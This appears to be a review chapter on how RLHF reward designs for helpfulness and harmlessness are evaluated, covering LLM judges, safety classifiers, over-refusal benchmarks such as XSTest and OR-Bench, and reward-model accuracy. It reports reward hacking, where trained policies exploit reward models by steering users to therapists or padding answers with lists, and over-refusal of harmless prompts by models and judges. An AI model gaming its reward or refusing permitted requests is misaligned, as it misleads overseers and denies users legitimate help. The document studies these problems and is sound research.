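In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six newer judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, assess responses to two sets of prompts. One set had 56 prompts about violence, self-harm and crime, and the other had 300 that asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. The table shows the judges' agreement on the English responses as Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa but handles more than two judges, with the raw rate of agreement in brackets.

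| Question put to the judges | Violence, self-harm and crime | Regulated advice and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Did the response refuse? | 0.90 (95%) | 0.40 (99.8%) |
| Was it helpful? | 0.78 (90%) | 0.19 (90%) |
| Was it safe? | 0.60 (92%) | −0.04 (74%) |

The bottom right cell shows how misleading raw agreement can be. Most of the judges called nearly all the advice safe, while Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of it unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. If five judges always answered "safe" and one always answered "unsafe", 10 of the 15 pairs would agree every time, a rate of 67%, but the verdicts would contain no information about which responses were safer.

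The judges did much better on refusals, which are easy to identify from the text, than on safety, which depends on what the judge counts as harm. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking narrower questions, such as whether a response contains misinformation, and these results support that. Harmlessness scores are likely to be more reliable for prompts about overt crimes than for prompts about questionable financial advice.

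Judges may also favour text that resembles their own. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns of a conflict of interest when a model scores a safety-trained version of itself or of a close relative. If both reward designs start from the same model, this bias should partly cancel, although the policy that changed less during training may keep more of the style the judge favours. Researchers can test only for the biases they think of. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, tried to overcome this limit by analysing more than 27,000 pairs of responses to extract the features that predict judges' choices, without a list of suspected biases.

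### Evaluator reward models

Scoring trained policies with a reward model that wasn't used to train them takes less compute. The model scores each response once per criterion, without comparing it to another response or requiring repeated sampling.

The reward model used for evaluation is usually larger than the ones used for training. Wang and colleagues trained policies against 220-million-parameter reward models, then scored them with much larger ones fitted to the same preference data. For policies trained on both criteria, they counted a response as a win if it beat the starting model's median response on both helpfulness and harmlessness. This converts scores in arbitrary units into an interpretable win rate. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, trained with 4-billion-parameter reward models and evaluated with 32-billion-parameter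 ones instead of human raters, who would have cost too much.

A policy learns to exploit mistakes in the reward model it is trained against, so a separate evaluator is needed. Bai and colleagues measured this effect by splitting their comparisons in half and fitting a reward model to each half. They trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the held-out model.

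Wang and colleagues found that policies trained on the plain harmlessness reward exploited it by telling users to talk to a therapist, doctor or lawyer, and that policies trained on the plain helpfulness reward did so by formatting more of their answers as lists. An evaluation that used the same reward models would continue to reward these behaviors.

Some studies nevertheless plot scores from the reward models used in training. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) trained policies for helpfulness and harmlessness on scores from two public reward models based on GPT-2, then used the same two models to plot the frontiers. Such a plot shows how well each method maximised those scores, but not whether it did so by producing better responses or by exploiting flaws in the reward models.

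Their plots have another weakness. Each point shows one policy's average score on one cluster of the 200 test prompts. Reward scores include arbitrary constants that differ from prompt to prompt, and these don't cancel when a frontier joins different policies' scores on different clusters. A method could gain a point on the frontier because one cluster happened to have high constants.

### Safety classifiers and harmful-response rates

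A safety classifier labels text as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard, from Meta, is a language model trained specifically for this, and researchers can also prompt a general model to do the same. A policy's harmful-response rate is the share of its responses that the classifier labels unsafe. The classifier runs once per response, and the rate can be interpreted without comparing the policy to another one, since zero means the classifier found no harmful responses.

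A simple rate of harmful responses ignores severity, so a mildly insulting reply and working instructions for a bomb count the same. It also distinguishes policies poorly once they are fairly safe. On 500 prompts, the difference between a 1% and a 2% rate is five responses.

Classifier errors can shift the rate by more than that. If a policy's true rate is $h$, and the classifier misses a share $f$ of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share $g$ of safe ones, the measured rate is

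$$h_{\text{measured}} = h(1-f) + (1-h)\,g.$$

This distorts a comparison mainly when $f$ and $g$ differ between the policies. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that even changes in output style could raise a safety judge's false negative rate by up to 0.24. Suppose two policies both give harmful answers to 20% of prompts, and the classifier raises no false alarms but, because of their different styles, misses 5% of one policy's harmful responses and 29% of the other's. The measured rates are then 19% and 14.2%, which makes the second policy look about a quarter safer.

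Vishnubhotla and colleagues also had Llama Guard 4 and the six judges rate the prompts themselves. On the set about violence, self-harm and crime, Llama Guard labelled 28.6% of prompts safe, while no judge labelled more than about 7% safe. However, the judges had a third label, "dual use", for prompts with both harmless and harmful purposes. If dual-use prompts are counted as safe, the judges' totals range from about 6% to 42%, with Llama Guard in the middle, so much of the apparent disagreement comes from the number of labels available.

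Yes-or-no labels can match human labels well when the cases are clear. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), three open models labeled responses as harmful or not, and human annotators agreed with the majority label on about 94% of a sample balanced between the two labels. That is far above the 62–71% in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study, but the judges there had a harder task. They had to choose the safer of two responses, and often both or neither would have passed as safe.

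### Tests of over-refusal

A policy can score well on all these measures of harmlessness by refusing many requests. Over-refusal benchmarks measure how often it refuses harmless ones.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, 25 in each of ten types. One type uses words that have a harmless second meaning, as in a question about how to "kill a Python process". Others ask about violence in video games, definitions of crimes, historical atrocities, or private facts about fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. The researchers edited the safe prompts as little as possible to make unsafe counterparts, for example by changing killing a process to killing a person. There are only 200 unsafe prompts because, in the four types about discrimination and privacy, each unsafe prompt is the counterpart of two safe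 ones.

Two of the researchers labelled each response as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, and they agreed on 94–98% of cases depending on the model. A partial refusal mixes compliance and refusal, for example by saying that killing time at the airport is unsafe and then suggesting ways to pass the time there. People, like the model judges, agree much more often on whether a response refused than on which response is better.

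The 2023 results show why the safe prompts are necessary.

| Model | Safe prompts refused (fully + partially) | Unsafe prompts refused (fully + partially) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% + 21.6% | 99.5% + 0.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% + 15.6% | 97.5% + 2.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% + 2% | 97.5% + 2% |
| Mistral 7B, with a safety prompt | 9.6% + 9.2% | 87.5% + 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% + 0.8% | 23.5% + 12.5% |

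Llama 2 with its original system prompt ranks first if models are scored only on unsafe prompts. GPT-4 refused nearly as many of those prompts as Llama 2 did, but only about a seventh as many safe ones.

Röttger and colleagues also tried two automatic ways of labelling responses. One searched for opening phrases such as "I'm sorry", and wrongly counted as a refusal a reply that began with condolences for a dead hamster. The other asked GPT-4 to classify each response. On safe prompts, both methods ranked the models in the same order as the hand labels. On unsafe prompts, GPT-4's labels ranked GPT-4 first, with 88% full refusals against 85% for Llama 2, whereas the hand labels ranked Llama 2 above GPT-4. The three-point gap is only six prompts, so this may be chance, but self-preference would produce this kind of error.

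XSTest is a limited measure of helpfulness because it counts any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, even a wrong one, and every prompt is a single English sentence. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't show that a policy handles longer or subtler requests well, though a high rate does reveal a problem. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that XSTest had become too easy, since Llama 3 70B answered nearly all the safe prompts properly.

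OR-Bench is much larger because language models wrote it. Cui and colleagues had one model write toxic prompts in ten categories and rewrite each into five prompts that looked harmful but weren't. Three other models voted on whether each result was safe to answer. This produced 80,000 prompts. The researchers then made a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models had refused. They also added about 600 toxic prompts so that a policy can't get a perfect result by answering everything.

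In a check against expert labels, the panel passed 16% of toxic prompts as safe. Cui and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the prompts were toxic before filtering, 1.8% of those that passed would still be toxic. The share is probably higher in the hard subset, because selecting prompts that several models refused also selects prompts they were right to refuse. A small share of the refusals counted as over-refusal on that subset may therefore be correct.

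Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found that the ones that refused more toxic prompts also refused more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The Claude models of the time refused most prompts of both kinds, while the Mistral models accepted most of both. Newer models generally refused fewer safe prompts than their predecessors. The newest models in the study date from 2024, so the scores are more useful for understanding how the benchmark behaves than for judging the models people use in 2026.

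Over-refusal persists, at least in specialised settings. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) tested models on translating and summarising criminal-court material, which routinely describes violence. The models refused 6.4% of the translations and 7.2% of the summaries. Three judges agreed almost perfectly on which responses were refusals (kappa of about 0.98), but they agreed so little on quality that the researchers dropped the quality ratings.

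Newer tests look at other aspects of refusal. Cui and colleagues mention PHTest, which generates harmless prompts that look harmful to suit a particular target model. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies how models refuse, using GPT-5.5 to label 3,200 responses after checking its labels against 100 responses labelled by people. Most of the models justified their refusals on ethical grounds, which puts the blame on the user. Two policies with the same refusal rate could differ a good deal in how they justify refusals, and users would presumably notice.

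### What a harmful-only axis rewards

Evaluators often count any refusal as harmless, sometimes by explicit instruction. *When Safety Speaks a Language* uses a judging prompt that treats an answer as safe if it refuses, repeats itself or makes no sense. Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as their standard for a sufficiently harmless response. This is reasonable for dangerous requests, but if the harmlessness score is based only on such requests, a policy can't lose points on it by refusing too much.

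Suppose a researcher tests three invented policies on 200 unsafe prompts, then adds 250 safe lookalikes in the style of XSTest.

| Policy | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe lookalikes answered | All prompts handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 198 of 200 (99%) | 150 of 250 (60%) | 348 of 450 (77%) |
| Selective | 188 of 200 (94%) | 240 of 250 (96%) | 428 of 450 (95%) |
| Refuses everything | 200 of 200 (100%) | 0 of 250 (0%) | 200 of 450 (44%) |

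The cautious policy scores five points higher than the selective one on the unsafe prompts alone, but 18 points lower when the lookalikes are included. Including them also moves the policy that refuses everything from first place to last.

Scoring helpfulness on ordinary requests would give a low score to the policy that refuses everything, but it could easily miss the problem with the cautious policy, which might write recipes and essays as well as the selective one. If their helpfulness scores were equal, the cautious policy would dominate the selective one on the frontier plot, even though it refuses 40% of the innocent users whose questions sound alarming.

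A score that combines the two kinds of prompt depends on how many of each the researcher included. The cautious policy still scores higher if unsafe prompts carry more than about 88% of the weight, which may be the right weight for a model that could help someone build a weapon. Reporting the two rates separately avoids building a choice of weights into the axis.

This could particularly affect comparisons of reward designs. If harmlessness is measured only on harmful prompts, refusing safe ones, such as the yogurt question in Lee and colleagues' experiment, doesn't lower the score, so the harmlessness end of a weighted-sum curve may look better than it is. A pooled policy can over-refuse too, and only a test that includes safe prompts resembling harmful ones would show which design does it more. Many safety benchmarks lack such a test. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that even some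 recent ones, such as AIR-Bench and SORRY-Bench, count refusal as the only desired response.

### Evaluators that learned from the same labels

A larger evaluator reward model avoids the training reward model's own errors, but it can still learn errors in the labels if both models were trained on the same ones. Suppose training raises a policy's score in three ways. Better responses add $g$, matching quirks in the labels (such as a preference for web links that don't work) adds $s$, and exploiting errors peculiar to the training reward model adds $e$. The policy's score then rises by $g+s+e$ under the training reward model, by $g+s$ under an evaluator fitted to the same labels, and by $g$ under raters who share none of the quirks.

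A policy trained on separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels may pick up the quirks of those labels. A policy trained on a pooled model of overall preferences, like those in PKU-SafeRLHF, has less reason to do so because it learned from a different judgement. Suppose the separate policy has $g = 1.0$, $s = 0.6$ and $e = 0.4$, while the pooled policy has $g = 1.2$ and only $0.1$ from those quirks.

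| Who scores the policies | Separate | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| The separate reward models used in training | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Larger evaluators fitted to the same separate labels | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Raters who share none of the quirks | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The separate policy beats the pooled policy by a wide margin under its own reward models and by a smaller margin under the larger evaluators, but the raters prefer the pooled policy. Bai and colleagues' split-half experiment wouldn't detect this disagreement, because the same group of crowdworkers supplied both halves of the data, so the gap between the two reward models measures only $e$.

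Human evaluation can be circular in the same way. Bai and colleagues drew their Elo raters from the crowdworkers whose choices had trained the reward models, and they also used some of the comparisons between models as training data. A policy that had learned those workers' preferences would score well with them and perhaps less well with other people.

The bias should be smaller when the pooled model and the separate pair learn from the same helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, as they do with HH-RLHF, because both policies can then pick up the same quirks. When the labels differ, researchers could also score the policies with an evaluator fitted to overall preferences, which would favor the pooled design. If the separate design scored higher under both kinds of evaluator, shared labels would be a poor explanation for its lead.

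## What a matched comparison holds equal

A fair evaluator can show which policy is better, but not why. To attribute a gain to separate reward models, researchers need to give both designs the same response pairs, number and kind of human labels, total reward-model size, reinforcement learning prompts, and number of policy runs and tuning trials. They also need to compare policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model and repeat the training with several random seeds. A difference in any of the matched conditions can produce a gain unrelated to pooling.

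### Response pairs, labels and prompts

Reward models are less reliable on text unlike their training data. Separate models trained on the newest policy's responses will therefore probably score new responses better than a pooled model trained on older ones, even if pooling itself does no harm. Dai and colleagues ran Safe RLHF for three rounds and collected fresh responses each time, but their pooled baseline used only the first round's responses. The fair comparison is therefore between that baseline and the first-round policy, since the third-round policy had two more rounds of data and training.

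Labels are harder to match. Four responses to one prompt make six pairs. For the pooled baseline, annotators gave one overall preference per pair, or six labels. For Safe RLHF, they gave six helpfulness preferences and six harmlessness preferences, and labeled each of the four responses safe or harmful, for 16 labels in all. The safety labels seem to matter, since the first-round cost model ranked 74.5% of harmlessness pairs correctly, compared with 69.5% for a version trained without them.

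Annotators also agreed more often on the separate questions (69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety) than on the overall preference (61.7%). This real advantage comes from asking clearer questions, so a pooled model trained on both sets of separate labels would have it too. That model would also match the separate design on both pairs and preference labels. If the comparison matched budgets instead, the pooled design would get more pairs, possibly many more, since annotation for Safe RLHF cost about $70,000, compared with about $120,000 for the training equipment.

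The prompts used in reinforcement learning matter because a policy trained on more attacks will probably resist more of them. Dai and colleagues changed their mix of prompts every round. In the first round, 3,491 of the 5,318 prompts were safety questions that the model still handled badly, and none were attacks written by the researchers. By the third round, 942 of the 5,550 prompts were safety questions of this kind and 636 were attacks written by the researchers.

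### Tuning, seeds and KL divergence

If a team tries seven settings for one design and one for the other, the first design has more chances to score well by luck. If all the settings are equally good and scores vary randomly between runs, the best of seven runs will score about 1.35 standard deviations above average. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. They also changed their adaptive method's cost limit, starting multiplier and multiplier learning rate between rounds. But they chose checkpoints the same way for every method, including the pooled baseline, which removes one possible source of unfairness.

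A badly tuned baseline can also create a false gain. *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared its fine-tuning method with weighted-sum reinforcement learning. About 35% of the baseline's responses repeated phrases or had fewer than five words, compared with 7% for the new method. The baseline's rate was already 36% after ordinary fine-tuning on the whole dataset, before reinforcement learning began, although Gu and colleagues attributed the problem to the weighted sum.

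Repeating only the policy training understates the variation, because the reward models also depend on their seeds. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models per task at each of three sizes, varying the seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, accuracy among models of the same size had a standard deviation of only 0.4 to 0.7 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

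Lee and colleagues report results over five seeds. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used three seeds for the main reinforcement-learning results in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. With three runs per design, a gap between two designs has to exceed about 2.3 standard deviations to be significant at the usual 5% level, compared with about 1.5 for five runs.

KL divergence matters because scores usually rise as a policy moves away from the starting model, until the policy begins exploiting the reward model's errors (reward hacking). Under the square-root pattern that Bai and colleagues found, a policy at a KL divergence of 36 gains a fifth more than a policy at 25 with the same reward model. Using the same penalty strength for both designs doesn't solve this, because one might be past its peak while the other is still improving. Coste and colleagues needed a penalty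 of 0.2 to stop a single reward model from being over-optimised, but only 0.01 for cautious combinations of five.

A better approach is to sweep the penalty for each design and compare the policies at equal KL divergence, as Wang and colleagues did for two ways of combining separate scores. Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence at each penalty strength, and they warn that a policy measured partway through training may not be the best available at that divergence. Both designs also need the same KL estimator. Coste and colleagues averaged half the squared log-ratio between the two models' probabilities, because the plain average is noisy and can be negative, so their values aren't comparable with plain averages from other studies.

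### Networks in memory

Many of these studies train the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. PPO normally uses four networks: the policy, the frozen starting model, the frozen reward model, and a value network. The value network predicts the reward that a partly written response will receive, and this prediction is used to calculate whether the response turned out better than expected.

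Training with a weighted sum of two reward models uses five networks. Safe RLHF uses six, because it adds a cost model and a second value network that predicts the cost. Dai and colleagues gave the reward and cost models 7 billion parameters each, the same as the policy.

The table gives estimated requirements, assuming every network has 7 billion parameters. With common training settings, a frozen network needs about 2 bytes of memory per parameter. A network in training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the optimiser stores gradients and running averages. Running a network takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and a training update takes about six.

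| Design | Networks | Parameters | Memory for the networks | Arithmetic per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 4 | 28 billion | 252 GB | 1.0 |
| Weighted sum, one value network | 5 | 35 billion | 266 GB | 1.1 |
| Reward and cost models, two value networks | 6 | 42 billion | 378 GB | 1.5 |

A second frozen reward model adds little compute. Most of the extra compute in the six-network version goes to training the second value network alongside the policy.

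### The cost of a frontier

To plot a whole frontier, a separate design needs only two reward models, however many points it has, while a pooled design needs a new one for each mixing ratio. Each point also needs its own policy run, so K points take K + 2 training runs with the separate design and 2K with the pooled one. With seven points and 7-billion-parameter models, the separate design takes nine runs and trains 14 billion reward-model parameters. The pooled design takes 14 runs and trains 49 billion.

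Let $p$ be the cost of one policy run with a pooled reward model, and $r$ the cost of fitting a reward model to the comparisons for one criterion. A pooled model that learns from both sets of comparisons costs $2r$. Using the arithmetic from the table above, the total costs are

$$C_{\text{pooled}} = K(2r + p), \qquad C_{\text{sum}} = 2r + 1.1Kp, \qquad C_{\text{cost model}} = 2r + 1.5Kp.$$

For K = 7, measured in pooled policy runs, they come to:

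| Design | Total | If $r = 0.1p$ | If $r = 0.5p$ | If $r = p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | $14r + 7p$ | 8.4 | 14.0 | 21.0 |
| Weighted sum | $2r + 7.7p$ | 7.9 | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| Reward and cost models | $2r + 10.5p$ | 10.7 | 11.5 | 12.5 |

The weighted sum uses less compute than pooling if fitting a reward model takes more than about 6% of the compute of a policy run. For the six-network version, the threshold is about 29%.

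The first round of Safe RLHF gives a rough idea of the real ratio. Each reward model was trained on about 31,000 pairs for two passes, while the policy generated about 32,000 responses. By the same rules of thumb, fitting one reward model took about 1.2 times as much arithmetic as a four-network policy run of that length. The ratio in hours would be lower, because accelerators are inefficient at generating text one token at a time. Even so, a full pooled curve probably takes more compute to produce than a separate one.

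That helps a developer who wants to choose the trade-off later, but it doesn't make any individual policy better. Methods such as BFPO, which train on preference data without a reward model, avoid much of this overhead.

Some studies report accelerator hours, but the totals cover different work. Lee and colleagues used 101.94 hours on A100 processors to train 11 weighted-sum policies on BeaverTails, and 18.53 hours to train two policies whose parameters they then interpolated. Both totals come to 9.27 hours per policy, so neither includes training the reward models. Their single policy that reads the desired weights in its prompt took 8.95 hours. *MetaAligner* (2024), by contrast, includes the training of seven reward models and the initial fine-tuning in its total for the weighted-sum baseline. *UC-MOA* (2025) also reports A100 hours, and the methods that train several models use the most.

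Gu and colleagues report 2,273 hours for five weighted-sum policies, or about 455 each. That is nearly 50 times the figure from Lee and colleagues, although both groups trained Llama 2 7B. A comparison therefore can't match two designs by using hours from different studies. Neither group gave its methods equal hours or included a pooled reward model.

### Two missing controls

A pair of 7-billion-parameter reward models has twice the capacity of the usual pooled baseline, so the obvious control is one pooled model with 14 billion parameters. Among the reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained, accuracy on helpfulness comparisons rose from 66.7% at 220 million parameters to 68.5% at 770 million and 69.2% at 3 billion. This is a gain of between 0.4 and 1 point per doubling in size, so size alone could explain a small difference in accuracy.

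The other control is two pooled models with their scores averaged. Averaging reduces reward hacking by itself, because a response that exploits an error in one model may not fool the other. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the average error for $J$ models with equal error variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right).$$

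Averaging two models with independent errors halves the error variance. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces the variance by a quarter, and at 0.9 by only 5%.

A weighted sum of separate models can also average out some of their error. If the two models' errors are independent and equally large, weights of $w$ and $1-w$ give a combined error whose variance is $w^2 + (1-w)^2$ times that of one model. This factor is 0.5 at equal weights, 0.82 at weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and 1 at either end of the curve. Averaging could therefore make the frontier for separate models bulge outwards in the middle, as would a real advantage of separate scores. However, each separate model is trained on only half the labels, so its errors may be larger to begin with.

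Averaging reward models can improve results even when the models differ only in their random seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues had a policy write several summaries and used reward models to pick the best. With a single 3-billion-parameter model, the chosen summaries beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time, according to a larger evaluator trained on the same labels. Averaging five models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%. Ensembles also did significantly better than single models on both summaries and helpfulness when PaLM 2 judged the results. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator's score sometimes fell while the training objective improved, most clearly with single models.

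Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data, changing only the initial output layer and the order of the examples. They treated a much larger reward model as the source of true preferences. When they used the small models to choose among up to 12,500 responses, combining all five improved the final score by up to about 30% over a single model. With a quarter of the training labels flipped, the improvement reached about 75%. Simply averaging the five models' scores also brought gains, but with flipped labels the average was still over-optimised. Combining models added to the gains from making each model larger, so a bigger pooled model can't substitute for an averaged pair.

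Averaging two models should help less than averaging five. In the formula above, averaging $J$ models reduces the variance by $\sigma^2(1-\rho)(J-1)/J$, so two models give five-eighths of the reduction that five give, whatever the correlation. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that the models share. In Eisenstein and colleagues' helpfulness experiment, the share of responses formatted as lists rose to about 50% under an ensemble of five, compared with about 8% in the preference data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) likewise describes ensembles as a partial remedy. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can detect a shared error from the models' scores alone, so close agreement between two pooled models doesn't show that their average is right.

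The cleanest version of this control would shuffle all the helpfulness and harmlessness labels together, split them into random halves, and fit a pooled model to each half. Both designs would then average the scores of two networks, with the same number of labels per network, and would differ only in whether the labels were sorted by criterion. Each mixing ratio would require a new pair of pooled models, so a seven-point curve would require $14r + 7.7p$ of compute. If fitting a reward model takes half as much compute as a policy run, that is equivalent to 14.7 policy runs, compared with 8.7 for the weighted sum and 21.7 for a curve from the 14-billion-parameter model trained on all the labels.

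Some ways to average use far fewer parameters, so they test the effect of averaging without also controlling for size. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several, including one network with several output heads, sets of small add-on weights for a shared network, and averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. The members in these variants also share most of their weights, or at least a common starting point, which probably makes their errors more correlated.

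### One pooled point against a separate curve

Suppose two designs have the same frontier, a quarter circle of radius 1, and researchers place evenly spaced policies on it. If the reference point is the centre of the circle, the hypervolume depends heavily on the number of policies.

| Policies on the same frontier | Hypervolume |
|---|---|
| 1 (in the middle) | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.71 |
| 11 | 0.74 |

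A separate curve with seven points would beat a single pooled point by 42%, even though neither design is better. Gu and colleagues had a milder form of this problem, with five weightings for the two most compute-intensive methods and 11 for the rest. In the example, that difference adds about 12%. It probably widened the gap between their method's hypervolume (0.75) and that of weighted-sum reinforcement learning (0.38), but it can't plausibly explain the whole gap.

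Checking whether the separate curve dominates the pooled point isn't much safer. If a separate policy and a pooled policy have the same true scores, and independent noise affects the helpfulness and harmlessness measurements, the separate policy will appear to dominate a quarter of the time. Other separate policies close by increase the chance that at least one will appear to dominate.

Dai and colleagues trained only one pooled policy, and it gained mostly in helpfulness. It could lie at the helpful end of a good pooled curve, but one point can't show where that curve runs. Researchers could train pooled policies at three or more mixing ratios, chosen so that the policies' harmlessness scores span the part of the separate curve they want to test. They could then compare helpfulness at equal harmlessness.

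Many frontier studies have no pooled curve. *Rewarded soups* (2023) uses weighted-sum policies as its reference, because the true frontier is unknown. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) plots helpfulness against harmlessness for three methods trained on PKU-SafeRLHF data, and all three keep the criteria separate.

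## Tests of reward-model accuracy

Comparing pooled and separate reward models takes the least work when no policy is involved. Researchers hold back some labelled pairs of responses from training, have each reward model score both responses in a pair, and count how often the response people chose gets the higher score. Guessing would be right half the time. Without a policy, there is no KL divergence to match and no reinforcement learning to tune, so researchers only have to match the labels, network size and training length.

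### How the cost of pooling changes with size

Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on 11 mixtures of their data that ran from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Models trained on one criterion alone did much worse than chance (50%) on the other, so they must have learned preferences that conflict with the other criterion. Harmlessness training presumably teaches a network to score wary replies above engaged ones, whereas people usually choose the engaged reply to an ordinary request.

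Mixing the data fixed this, and it worked better in larger models. The largest models lost accuracy mainly near the two ends of the range of mixtures, while the smallest had a more distinct peak in the middle. In another experiment, Bai and colleagues kept the data fixed and multiplied the harmlessness loss by up to 10. Raising the multiplier from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% at 13 million parameters but only 1.5% at 52 billion. (These figures are presumably percentage points, since the paper also describes them as increases in the error rate.) Average accuracy over the two criteria was higher with a multiplier of 2 or 3 than with 1, which makes sense because the collection has about twice as many helpfulness comparisons as harmlessness ones.

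The mixture experiment overstates how much accuracy is lost by pooling, because some of the loss in the middle of the range comes from having fewer labels per criterion. Every mixture contained 42,000 comparisons, so an even mixture had 21,000 for each criterion, half as many as a single-criterion model got. Two separate models would have used 84,000 in total. Sharing a network doesn't in itself reduce accuracy. When Bai and colleagues pooled their dialogue data with comparisons of summaries, large reward models did as well on both as models trained on each alone.

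Two later studies gave each criterion about the same number of pairs in the separate and pooled designs. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, trained a reward model on each of five public datasets and another on all five together, with about 40,000 pairs from each dataset. Two of the five were the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, used HH-RLHF alone. They trained each of six small networks on the helpfulness half, the harmlessness half and the whole dataset, with three random seeds each time, for a total of 54 reward models.

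The table's "separate" column shows the average of the helpfulness model's accuracy on helpfulness pairs and the harmlessness model's accuracy on harmlessness pairs. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Study | Network | Separate | Pooled | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Pythia 1.4B | 68.4% | 64.8% | 3.7 |
| | Pythia 2.8B | 69.5% | 66.6% | 2.8 |
| | Llama 2 7B | 74.0% | 72.4% | 1.6 |
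| | Llama 2 13B | 75.1% | 73.9% | 1.2 |
| Tanwar and Atanasova | SmolLM2 135M | 70.5% | 64.4% | 6.1 |
| | SmolLM2 360M | 72.5% | 68.5% | 4.0 |
| | SmolLM2 1.7B | 74.1% | 73.2% | 1.0 |
| | GPT-2 small | 69.7% | 64.9% | 4.8 |
| | GPT-2 medium | 71.7% | 68.2% | 3.5 |
| | GPT-2 large | 70.6% | 64.7% | 5.9 |

The pooled models trail everywhere, but the gap narrows as the networks grow, except in GPT-2 large. That model's pooled accuracy varied far more between seeds than any other's, so something may have gone wrong in training. Three-fifths of the pool in Zeng and colleagues' experiment came from datasets other than the helpfulness and harmlessness ones, so the gap doesn't purely reflect a conflict between those two goals. Pooling often improved accuracy on the other datasets. It raised the Llama 2 7B model's accuracy from 67.1% to 72.0% on WebGPT, a set of comparisons between answers to factual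 questions that originally had only about 17,000 training pairs.

Among the smallest networks, separate models apparently don't win just because two models have more parameters than one. Two 135-million-parameter SmolLM2 models, with 270 million parameters between them, average 70.5%, while one pooled 360-million-parameter model gets 68.5%. A pair of GPT-2 small models also beats one pooled GPT-2 medium, which is bigger than both together. At larger sizes, the pooled 1.7-billion-parameter model beats a pair of 360-million-parameter models by 0.6 points, but it has more than twice their combined parameters.

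The number of training steps doesn't explain the gap either. Tanwar and Atanasova trained every model for two passes over its data. The pooled dataset had about 161,000 pairs, so the pooled model could take about as many updates as the two separate models combined. That is more than either separate model could take, but the comparison with the pair is fair because both designs use each label twice. If the extra updates mattered, they should have helped the pooled model.

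### Accuracy before and after combining the scores

The "separate" column gives accuracy under ideal sorting, where every helpfulness pair goes to the helpfulness model and every harmlessness pair goes to the harmlessness model. The pooled model has to infer from the text which standard applies. Policy training with a weighted sum involves no such sorting, because both separate models score every response.

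Zeng and colleagues averaged the five single-dataset models' scores for each response and measured the accuracy of the average on the same pairs.

| Network | Test pairs | Matching separate model | Pooled model | Average of five separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Helpfulness | 73.1% | 72.1% | 61.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Harmlessness | 74.8% | 72.7% | 54.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | Helpfulness | 75.3% | 73.9% | 56.0% |
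| Llama 2 13B | Harmlessness | 74.8% | 73.9% | 49.4% |

When their scores were averaged, the separate models fell 10 to 25 points behind the pooled one. A careful weighted sum of two models would probably do better, because Zeng and colleagues describe their average as naive and only one of their five models had learned from harmlessness labels. A sum also isn't meant to reproduce the labels of a single criterion, since a developer who gives helpfulness some weight on dangerous requests will sometimes want to depart from the harmlessness label. But that doesn't explain the loss on helpfulness pairs, where most requests are ordinary and a developer would want the helpful response to score higher. If separate models lead by one or two points when each criterion is measured alone, that lead could easily disappear when their scores are combined.

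### Llama 2's overlapping models

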